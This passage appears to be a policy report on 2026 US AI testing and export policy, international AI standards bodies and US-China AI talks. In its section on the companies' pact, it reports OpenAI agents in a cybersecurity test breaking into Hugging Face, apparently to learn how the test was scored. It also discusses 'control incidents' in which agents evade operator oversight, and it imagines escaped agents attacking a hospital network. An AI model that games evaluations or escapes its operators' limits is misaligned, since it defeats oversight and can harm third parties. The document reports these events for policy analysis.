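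The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a continuation of the president's earlier policy, including the repeal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" rules. The order continues Biden's policy at least as clearly, since his administration also got access to models before release through voluntary agreements. Biden's administration went further only in requiring developers to report their test results, which Trump's order does not require. The order also may not be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

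Classified tests are an even worse basis for standards than the center's private benchmarks, which it at least described in public. Under the June order, a developer can find out that its model is covered but may not learn which tasks put it over the threshold.

The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 7 August, Tucker (2026) had reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the new process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details remained confidential.

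The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The NSA has a clear reason to keep its test tasks secret. The case for hiding the rules of a voluntary scheme is weaker, because publishing them would mostly reveal who gets access to a model, for how long and under what protections.

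### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration forced two models off the market. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic, in a letter to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, and that someone could use them for cyberattacks.

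Anthropic disabled both models. Export-control law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and online providers rarely know their users' citizenship. Disabling the models for everyone was probably the only quick way to comply.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other AI companies. This does not legally contradict the June order. Trump had written that nothing in that section of the order authorized licensing, but Lutnick used a different power that the Commerce Department already had. The distinction makes little practical difference to developers, because if the department can stop a release by letter, a careful company will ask for permission first, even under a voluntary framework.

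The administration denied wanting this outcome. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said innovation was the first priority "but our hands were tied". Axios attributed the breakdown partly to bad personal relations between Anthropic and officials, who thought the company communicated poorly. The official said the earlier fight with the Pentagon was unrelated.

The ban lasted 19 days. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, and that OpenAI had at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If officials had good evidence that the models could help a hostile intelligence service, a ban that short was a small sacrifice. But customers had no warning, and the government published no assessment that would let them judge the evidence.

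A published standard could have reduced this problem by setting out how to test a model's safeguards against misuse and what result was good enough. Anthropic could then have tested its models against the standard before release, and Lutnick could have cited the requirement they failed. Without a standard, the decision looked personal, and Axios could plausibly explain it by how well the people involved got along.

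The episode also made it harder to sell American AI abroad. The administration wants foreign ministries and companies to build on American models, but in June it showed that a letter from Washington could cut off every user abroad. Within a week, Lutnick was holding meetings alongside the G7 summit about widening access to advanced models. A cautious foreign buyer who noticed both events would have had a new reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

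### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

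Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the directive had intensified debate in Washington about who should oversee reviews of frontier models. The Journal's sources saw the June order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross, and some officials complained that it assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

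The center still published some of its work, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and later added an item on GLM-5.3. In October it issued guidance on incidents. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which followed in November, covers measuring how much AI helps people do harmful or difficult things.

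The assessments after June all concerned Chinese models, with some American results included for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment included scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on building attacks. Six days later, the text on Kimi K3 mostly compared it with the average results of "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". It did not name the best closed models, which had completed the simulated attack in six or seven of ten attempts. NIST's list of the center's publications includes no separate assessment of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the models that Lutnick had considered too dangerous to export.

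The center had published few of its findings even before June. It had finished more than 40 evaluations by May, but its public reports covered only a handful of models. Its last separate report on an American model seems to have been the old institute's joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The pause therefore made the center's usual practice mandatory, when its findings had become more important.

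Senator Ted Budd objected within weeks, in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He agreed that the NSA had "world-class" expertise and that adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that the two bodies should work together and that published findings help outside researchers and the companies that build tests, and he asked for publication "to the extent possible". Members of Congress raised more questions in August, including Representative Ro Khanna, who complained about the missing propaganda results.

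OpenAI also supported the center. In early June, just before the Journal's report, it called on the government to strengthen the center, and by August it was asking for the center to get more money and support. A company has its own reasons to want this, since one competent federal tester is easier to deal with than several agencies with different demands, and a good result from a government laboratory helps to sell a model.

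Those who favour secrecy can point to real dangers. A detailed report might show attackers which model to use and which kinds of software it breaks most reliably. If the tests use unpatched vulnerabilities, publishing the tasks would reveal those vulnerabilities to criminals. Companies may also be more willing to lend the government a model without safeguards if they know that embarrassing results will stay private.

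The testers could publish overall scores, the method and the state of the safeguards while keeping the exploits classified. The British institute published Mythos Preview's success rates without explaining how to repeat the attacks, so American secrecy could not hide the model's abilities anyway. Buyers can now read the US government's findings on Chinese models, but for American models they have to rely mostly on the developers' own accounts. That may help American sales for a while, but it gives foreign governments good reason to doubt that the center's tests are neutral.

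### "Super intelligence"

In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he disliked the word "artificial" because it made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump signed the order telling agencies to use that term on 29 September.

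According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the executive order requires agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. The new term keeps federal law's existing definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

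That definition includes the spam filter on a civil servant's email. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses humans at almost everything, so a US official and a foreign colleague can now mean very different things by nearly the same word. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

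Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI, including any change to the statute's definition of AI. It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline. A proposal would have no legal effect until Congress passed it, so the existing definition still applies.

The order also gave the center its second new name in less than a year and a half. By mid-October it was signing its work as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official tasks stayed almost the same. The change of vocabulary is mainly a nuisance for standards work. Wiley warned that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. SC 42, for instance, calls its subject artificial intelligence, so an American expert who takes a NIST draft there will have to translate its terms back.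 A company that sells to both Washington and Brussels may need two sets of documents for one product.

### The companies' pact and the incident guidance

That month, Trump asked the leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He was responding to reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control. In July, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored, according to the independent evaluator METR. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that Trump both supported self-regulation and promised to keep America's lead over China.

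The newsletter writer Eric Gerard Ruiz also reported in *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"* that company chiefs had signed a safety pledge. Stanciuc described six signatures next to Trump's on a document that he posted under the title of the renaming order. They belonged to Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

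By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept to the pact. Unless outsiders can see a company's test results, they can't easily tell whether its promise to police itself has changed what it does.

The center supplied some of the missing detail in October, together with the NSA and CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. They fall into five stages:

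- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and train staff to respond.
- **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring itself works and is secure.
- **Respond:** preserve evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents run again.
- **Report:** coordinate with those affected, notify the government and inform the public.

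The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that get around the limits or oversight set by their operator. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. The definition therefore covers an agent that leaves its test network of its own accord to look for the answers, but not a hijacked agent that sends out passwords.

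This is a considerable change from Lutnick's June 2025 task list for the center, which left out models that act autonomously and used "security" for problems that usually involve an enemy. Sixteen months later, the center was advising companies on failures that by definition involve no enemy. Kratsios had complained in July 2025 about tests for existential risk, yet the NSA was now addressing the loss of control over AI systems, which much of that testing concerns. The guidance shows that the center and the NSA can produce something useful together, as Budd had hoped.

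The practices are still voluntary, and their details are expected to change with new technical solutions. But they are written so that others can use them. A standards committee could turn "verify containment before resuming" into a requirement with a test, and a company's customers could ask for it in a contract.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who requested anonymity. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks.

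Critics fear that political officials could change or suppress the center's findings to please the industry, even on cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued more broadly in June that cuts to agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

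Others think the center would gain from being closer to the president. It might become more prominent and get more money, which it needs. A warning about a dangerous model is only useful if someone with authority reads it before the release. In June the people with authority were Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and the head of the NSA, and a small office in a measurement agency could easily be left out of their meetings.

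Events in 2026 support the critics more than the optimists, though the evidence is thin. The White House reportedly removed one director over his former employer, and one of its officials helped stop the public reports. In both cases, the White House influenced the center without formally changing the reporting line. The promised benefits had not arrived by November, when the allocation was still $10 million and the director's post was still empty.

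The arrangement was also informal, which made it harder to tell who was responsible. When staff formally belong to NIST but take guidance from a White House office, NIST and that office can each say that the other made the decision. All federal agencies ultimately answer to the president, and Congress could reasonably decide that the White House should supervise frontier testing directly. Congress would then know whom to question about a suppressed report.

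### Bills to give the center a legal basis

Congress could settle much of this by statute, and it had tried before Trump returned to office. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill by Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young that would have authorized the AI Safety Institute. That September the House Science Committee approved the bill that Jay Obernolte later promised to reintroduce without "safety" in its name. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

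No successor appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Sponsors of a new bill would find the center's name and budget easier to settle than its publication rules. The bill could require the center to publish its assessments of American models unless the NSA gives a reason for withholding a particular finding, or allow it to publish only what the White House clears. Sponsors would also have to decide whether a president can dismiss the director at will. Legal protection would make it harder to remove a director because of a past employer, but would probably also make the president less willing to sign the bill.

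## July 2025 to December 2026: the international standards bodies and direct talks with China

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China published its own at an AI conference in Shanghai. Beijing promised to support the international bodies whose work on AI the White House had criticized, and Premier Li Qiang proposed creating a new one. Over the next sixteen months, China claimed credit for dozens of international AI standards. The United States quit dozens of international organizations and rejected global governance of AI at the UN, but it kept an American at the head of the ITU. Trump and Xi Jinping then began discussing AI risks directly.

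### The Chinese action plan

None of the 13 points in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions the United States. Beijing wanted governments to use the UN as the "main channel" for digital governance and to support two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance.

Beijing supported the ITU, ISO and IEC by name in the main passage on standards. It wanted industry to help write and revise standards faster, on subjects including security and ethics. It also called for common standards for computing power and for AI's use of energy and water.

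| Subject | AI Action Plan (US) | Chinese action plan |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | On the list of bodies the White House criticized | The "main channel" |
| ITU | Officials should "counter authoritarian influence" there | Supported, along with ISO and IEC |
| Bias | NIST should remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework | Countries should "eliminate algorithmic bias" |
| Climate and energy | NIST should remove climate change from the framework | Countries should set efficiency standards together |
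| Technology trade | Sell full-stack packages to allies, restrict exports to rivals | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Open models | Encouraged | Encouraged |

Governments of countries with no AI industry would probably prefer the Chinese text. It offers joint laboratories, training and shared data without calling on them to join an alliance. But it has no budget, deadline or named project, so they could not hold Beijing to these offers.

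The plan's choice of ISO, IEC and the ITU suits China. Each country has one national member in ISO and IEC, and the ITU's members are governments, so Beijing can coordinate a single position. The plan does not mention the IEEE or the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers take part as individuals or for their companies and Americans have long been strong. But the choice is also an ordinary one, because the three bodies are the best-known international standards bodies, and the words "such as" leave room for others.

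The plan's promise on bias commits China to less than it seems to, because the plan is based on "respecting national sovereignty", which leaves each government free to decide what its own models may say. A Chinese company could follow every point in the plan and still train a model to repeat the Communist Party's account of Chinese history.

Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on the day the plan came out, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The plan does not mention the organization. Chinese officials said members would coordinate their governance rules and technical standards. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, but it was still a proposal at the end of 2025.

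The idea fits awkwardly with a plan that makes the UN the main channel. China would have far more say in an organization it founded and hosted than it has in SC 42, where it casts one vote. American officials would find it hard to object in principle to standards from such a body, because they have long argued that any organization that follows the World Trade Organization's principles can write international standards. They could better object to the body's procedures if Beijing turned out to control the agenda.

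### Seventy-eight "Chinese-led" standards

In November 2026 an official of China's State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees the national standards body, said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The official described 29 as general standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular uses, including smart cities and manufacturing.

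"Led" has no fixed meaning in standards work. A country might say it led a standard because:

- its national body proposed the project;
- one of its experts edited the text;
- one of its experts ran the working group; or
- its national body provided the committee's secretariat.

Four countries can fill these roles on one project. If China proposes a standard for AI in water networks, a German edits it, a Korean runs the working group and France provides the secretariat, all four governments can truthfully say they led it. The published standard may also differ a lot from China's proposal, because every member can comment on drafts.

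The official did not name the bodies that the 78 standards belong to, or say how many had been published. Most are probably ISO and IEC projects, since a different Chinese ministry handles work in the ITU. This makes the number hard to compare with others, such as the more than 470 AI standards that the ITU said in November 2025 it had published or was developing. The two figures may cover entirely different documents, so they can't be used to calculate the share of the world's AI standards that China leads. ITU standards also tend to take much less time than ISO's, so a country that works mainly in the ITU can build up a long list more quickly.

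Even within one body, a count gives a short vocabulary the same weight as a standard that auditors use to certify companies. It may also include work that is never published, since a proposal can fail its first ballot. The Chinese agency highlighted a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes, which it called the world's first international standards "proposal" on governing the technology.

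The figure of 78 is still better evidence of Chinese influence than the documents leaked in 2019, which concerned only proposals to the ITU. Even if China had a major role in only half of the 78, its experts are doing much of the routine work. Smart cities are also the field where Americans worried most about surveillance.

A researcher could find out whether this has changed anything by taking one committee's published AI standards, recording who proposed and edited each, and comparing the first drafts with the final texts. The researcher could then look for foreign tenders and laws that cite those standards. This would be slow but, unlike a total, it would show whether Chinese companies gained an advantage.

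Chinese organizations are also active at the ITU. Tech Policy Press reported that a state-backed research academy leads a push there on AI evaluation, and that Chinese experts lead a group on embodied AI, which covers robots and other machines. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western business leaders were no longer familiar with the ITU. He said the Chinese, by contrast, "have planned it, they have organized themselves".

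### The United States at the UN

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of the scientific panel that the Chinese plan supports. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

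American officials repeated their opposition to global rules that month at an AI summit in India. UN Secretary-General António Guterres defended the panel there as a source of "facts we can trust", Common Dreams reported. The scientific panel has no power to regulate, but American officials presumably worried that its findings could become the basis for binding demands on companies.

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in the remark, but The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), based on Reuters and AFP reports, quotes the same phrase. Earlier that day Guterres had called for a multilateral framework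 for managing AI risks and asked the leading countries to share information about emerging dangers.

Some of the companies that Trump wanted to protect from such a scheme disagreed. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN that week to ask for international oversight. Guterres is stepping down after ten years, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor will be critical for AI governance. The United States can veto candidates in the Security Council, so it will have a large say in the UN's next steps.

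### Which withdrawals affect standards

In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations, but the ITU was not among them. He had already decided to leave the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

| Body | US decision | Work related to AI |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Leaves at the end of December 2026 | A 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI |
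| WHO | Left in January 2026 | Guidance for governments on AI in health |
| Freedom Online Coalition | Among the 66 | Joint government statements on AI and human rights |
| Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | Among the 66 | Helps governments improve their cybersecurity |
| ITU | Stayed | Writes AI standards |

None of the bodies the United States left writes technical AI standards the way SC 42 does, so the direct loss is small. The WHO may be the most important exception in practice. It worked for years with the ITU on methods for testing medical AI, and health ministries with few experts often follow WHO advice. An American company selling a diagnostic model to such a ministry may now have to meet expectations that no American official helped shape.

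Leaving the Freedom Online Coalition is harder to reconcile with the AI Action Plan. The White House had complained about Chinese companies trying to shape surveillance standards, and governments with the same concern could use the coalition to agree on what to say. The State Department can still contact those governments individually, but that takes more work.

### SC 42 and the renamed network of institutes

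The president could not have taken the United States out of SC 42 with the same order, because the American member is ANSI, a private organization. An American still chairs the committee. Outsiders can see little of what the United States has argued for there since 2025, because ISO and IEC don't publish how each national body votes. The clearest public sign of what American experts want the committee to work on is NIST's outlines for standards on documenting and testing AI systems, which contain nothing aimed at China.

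The administration also stayed in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States had launched in 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over its coordination. With the new name, the network dropped "safety", as the American and British institutes had already done, and moved closer to NIST's traditional work on measurement.

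This small group could help American proposals more than speeches about dominance would. Nine of its ten founding members are countries, and each can have a vote in SC 42. If their testers agree on how to measure an agent's resistance to hijacking, for example, a draft standard based on that method would reach the committee with supporters who had already used the method. China is not a member of the group, but its delegates to SC 42 could judge the method by its results.

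### What governments wanted from Doha

The ITU's member states meet every four years to elect its leaders and set its work programme. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 delegates came to the 2026 conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November. The conference was the most important test of the administration's approach to the six bodies named in the AI Action Plan, because the ITU is the only one of them that regularly writes AI standards.

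The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), submitted in March, requested no changes to the ITU's constitution or convention, the treaties that govern it. This is a conventional position for a government that is broadly satisfied with an institution. American officials wrote that the existing text supported "the important work of the Union" and that members could change the organization's direction through resolutions instead of amendments.

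Their proposal on AI was far more combative. It concerned Resolution 214, the ITU's basic text on AI, which the United States had helped to create. The resolution came partly from Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), a draft that delegates combined with a European one at the previous conference, in Bucharest.

In 2026 the United States wanted to rewrite the resolution, as Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, explained in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The American text would:

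- replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence";
- delete references to concerns that the members share; and
- bar the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

Five other proposals on the same resolution came from the African group, the Arab group, the European telecommunications administrations, Australia, and China jointly with India and Vietnam. Rutkowski described all five as modest. The United States sought a large change and had no partners, whereas China had two, one of them a regional rival. The European Union had also prepared early. On 8 June, ministers approved a set of common positions, the Council of the European Union's *ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026).

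The last of the American demands would have cut some of ITU's existing work. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups the agency's AI activities under three headings, including "Standards and Policy". Washington wanted ITU to keep the standards work and drop most of the policy work. American companies had asked the State Department for something similar years earlier.

Standards and ethics are hard to separate, though. The human rights objection to the Chinese facial-recognition proposals reported in 2019 was an ethical one, and an American delegate would have had weaker grounds for it if the ITU could not work on the ethics of AI. The delegate could still argue that such a standard supports regulation and so falls outside the ITU's remit, but a Chinese delegate would answer that the standard only describes a camera.

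China had used the terms that Washington was abandoning. The APT's *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector* lists a proposal for a 2025 ITU development conference that called for standards work to ensure AI "safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. The APT is a group of Asia-Pacific governments. The proposal's lead contact was at China Telecom, one of the companies named in the 2019 leak, and the other contacts were from India, Malaysia and Iran.

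Governments also disagreed over whether to reopen negotiations on the treaty that governs international telecommunications or stop reviewing it, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. They disputed the ITU's role in managing internet addresses and names, which private and technical organizations now handle.

### What the conference decided

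On 12 November ITU members re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as secretary-general. She ran unopposed and received 164 of the 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. In 2022 she had beaten a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. She was the first American and the first woman to hold the post, and Neenan (2026), in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU*, described her as Washington's preferred candidate.

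The result was a success for American diplomacy, but it gives the United States limited control over the ITU. The secretary-general runs the ITU's staff and budget and represents it in public. She does not vote on standards, and the ITU's constitution forbids her to take instructions from any government, including her own. Many of the states that voted for her had also voted for the UN panel her government opposed, so the 164 votes do not show support for American AI policy.

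The other election results were mixed for Washington. Seizo Onoe, a Japanese official, remained head of the standardization bureau, the post that matters most for standards. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) reported that the United States and China both won seats on the ITU's council, which oversees its spending, and on the board that settles disputes over radio frequencies, while Russia won no seats on either.

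Alexander, a former American official, concluded that the elections left "democratic nations in control of ITU leadership". That is true of four of the five top posts, but the deputy secretary-general is from Bahrain, a monarchy whose elected chamber has limited powers.

On AI, the members agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and best practices, and help developing countries build skills. Gibson's summary of the priorities leaves out AI ethics and regulation, as the United States wanted. But the priorities refer to "AI" and never to "super intelligence", the term Washington had proposed. Neither detail establishes what happened to the American draft, because a list of priorities can omit much of what a resolution contains. The ITU posted the provisional texts on 27 November but limited access to authorized users.

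Other agreed priorities suggest that the United States did not reshape the agenda. The members promised to address the effects of telecommunications on climate change, a subject the White House had told NIST to remove from its guidance. They also agreed to advance "AI-enabled smart sustainable cities", a field in which China says it has led work on international standards. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the final documents.

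### Can the United States compete in bodies it attacks?

Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, and other critics argue that the United States cannot counter China in bodies that it disparages or leaves. Their argument is based on how delegates win votes. An American who wants Kenya's support on a draft has to ask a Kenyan delegate whose government uses WHO guidance and may have backed the UN panel. That government has just heard the US president call such cooperation a globalist scheme. A Chinese delegate can ask for the same support while promising training and equipment.

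Before Doha, an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned that if the United States "reflexively rejects certain phrases or concepts", it would be left out of the discussions, because "a vote of one does not win at the ITU". The article recommended working through the regional body for the Americas. The United States instead submitted its rewrite of Resolution 214 alone, whereas Canada had joined it in 2022.

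The administration's defenders can argue that it is choosing the bodies that matter. It left organizations that issue statements about ethics and stayed in those that write standards and allocate radio frequencies. It also campaigned for Bogdan-Martin, who won. Alexander supports part of this argument, noting that Europe and the Trump administration cooperated in the ITU despite their quarrels elsewhere, and judges that the United States has largely prevailed there on internet governance.

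The reply is strongest on elections, because the vote in Doha showed that governments will support a good American candidate even when they dislike American policy. But the victory on internet governance that Alexander describes took decades, and she credits much of it to a concession, which is nearly the opposite of announcing a plan to dominate AI standards. In 2016 Washington gave up its contract with ICANN, the body that manages internet names, so it could no longer be accused of controlling the internet.

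The critics' case is strongest on the texts, where numbers and patience matter more. The final version of Resolution 214 will be good evidence for or against it. If the resolution bars the ITU from AI governance, the United States got a conference of 179 states to accept a difficult demand while attacking the UN, and Mok's argument will need qualifying. If the resolution changed only slightly, the CEPA article was right.

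Neither side gives much weight to the ordinary meetings between conferences. A study group may discuss a draft on AI evaluation for two years, and the country whose engineers attend every session will have more influence on the draft than a president or a secretary-general. China's organized effort gives it an advantage in these meetings regardless of how the United States talks about the UN. Sending more engineers would help the United States more than giving a better speech, but companies will pay for their travel only if they think the standard will affect sales.

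### The September dialogue

Three days after Trump's speech to the General Assembly, the White House announced an agreement on AI with China. Xi had come to Washington for a state visit, where he asked for safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House announced the agreement in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes the American and Chinese announcements side by side. They are almost identical except for the dialogue's name, which is "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American version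 and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to use the American term, but the Chinese government evidently did not feel bound to use it.

ChinaTechNews compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. An AI channel could help in a similar way if agents escaped from an American company's test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and broke into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers. American officials could quickly call to tell them that it was an accident, which addresses to block and how the agents were getting in.

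The call would work only if the two governments had already agreed on what is in effect a small technical standard: what counts as an incident, who reports it, how soon, and how much technical detail to share. The company would probably know about an incident before its government did, so each country would also need a rule or a promise that companies report quickly.

The American incident guidance of October 2026 could be a starting point. But its definition of a "control incident" leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked, and the other country would surely want to hear about those.

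### "Joint guardrails" in Shenzhen

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. That month Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

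Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, saying on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

Without the text, the promise could mean very different things. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described it as covering major military decisions, such as launching a large strike, and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent's version covers all military decisions that use AI. For example, a ship's defence system may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. It could fire by itself under the narrow reading, but under the broad one an officer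 would have to take some part, and nobody has said whether switching the system on beforehand would be enough.

Joe Biden had reached an understanding with Xi in Peru in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was narrower but firmer than the Shenzhen understanding, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the Peru meeting.

### Whether the talks change the 2025 policy

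The talks did not change most of the 2025 policy. Trump had objected to control by international bodies, and a deal between two presidents does not create one. He rejected global AI regulation again the week of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The new American rule on advanced chips took effect the same week.

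The announcements also make no change to standards work, and in their passages on AI neither government assigned any task to NIST, China's standards agency, SC 42 or the ITU. The AI Action Plan therefore still directs American delegates to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies. An American engineer could oppose a Chinese draft on AI security in the same week that a State Department official asks Chinese officials to help define a security incident.

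The talks do revise one view from 2025, that dangerous AI comes mainly from adversaries. A channel for incidents makes sense only if each country's own systems can also cause unintended harm that the other needs to know about. Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about such dangers, and within days Trump had agreed to do part of this with China, outside the UN.

If "joint guardrails" ever come to mean limits on what companies may build, they would also weaken the argument that competition with China rules out regulation at home, because a limit that binds both countries would not make either fall behind the other. Sceptics can answer that the limit would bind only the country that kept its word, so its effect depends largely on whether each country can verify the other's compliance.

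At present the United States can check China's models much more easily than China can check American ones. American testers can download and test Chinese open-weight models, as they did with DeepSeek and Kimi. Chinese testers cannot do this with the strongest American models, because their weights are secret. Beijing would have to rely on results from the American companies or from a US government center that has largely stopped publishing on American models. Any serious guardrail would therefore need tests that both countries accept, and a way for each to see the other's results without gaining access to the models.
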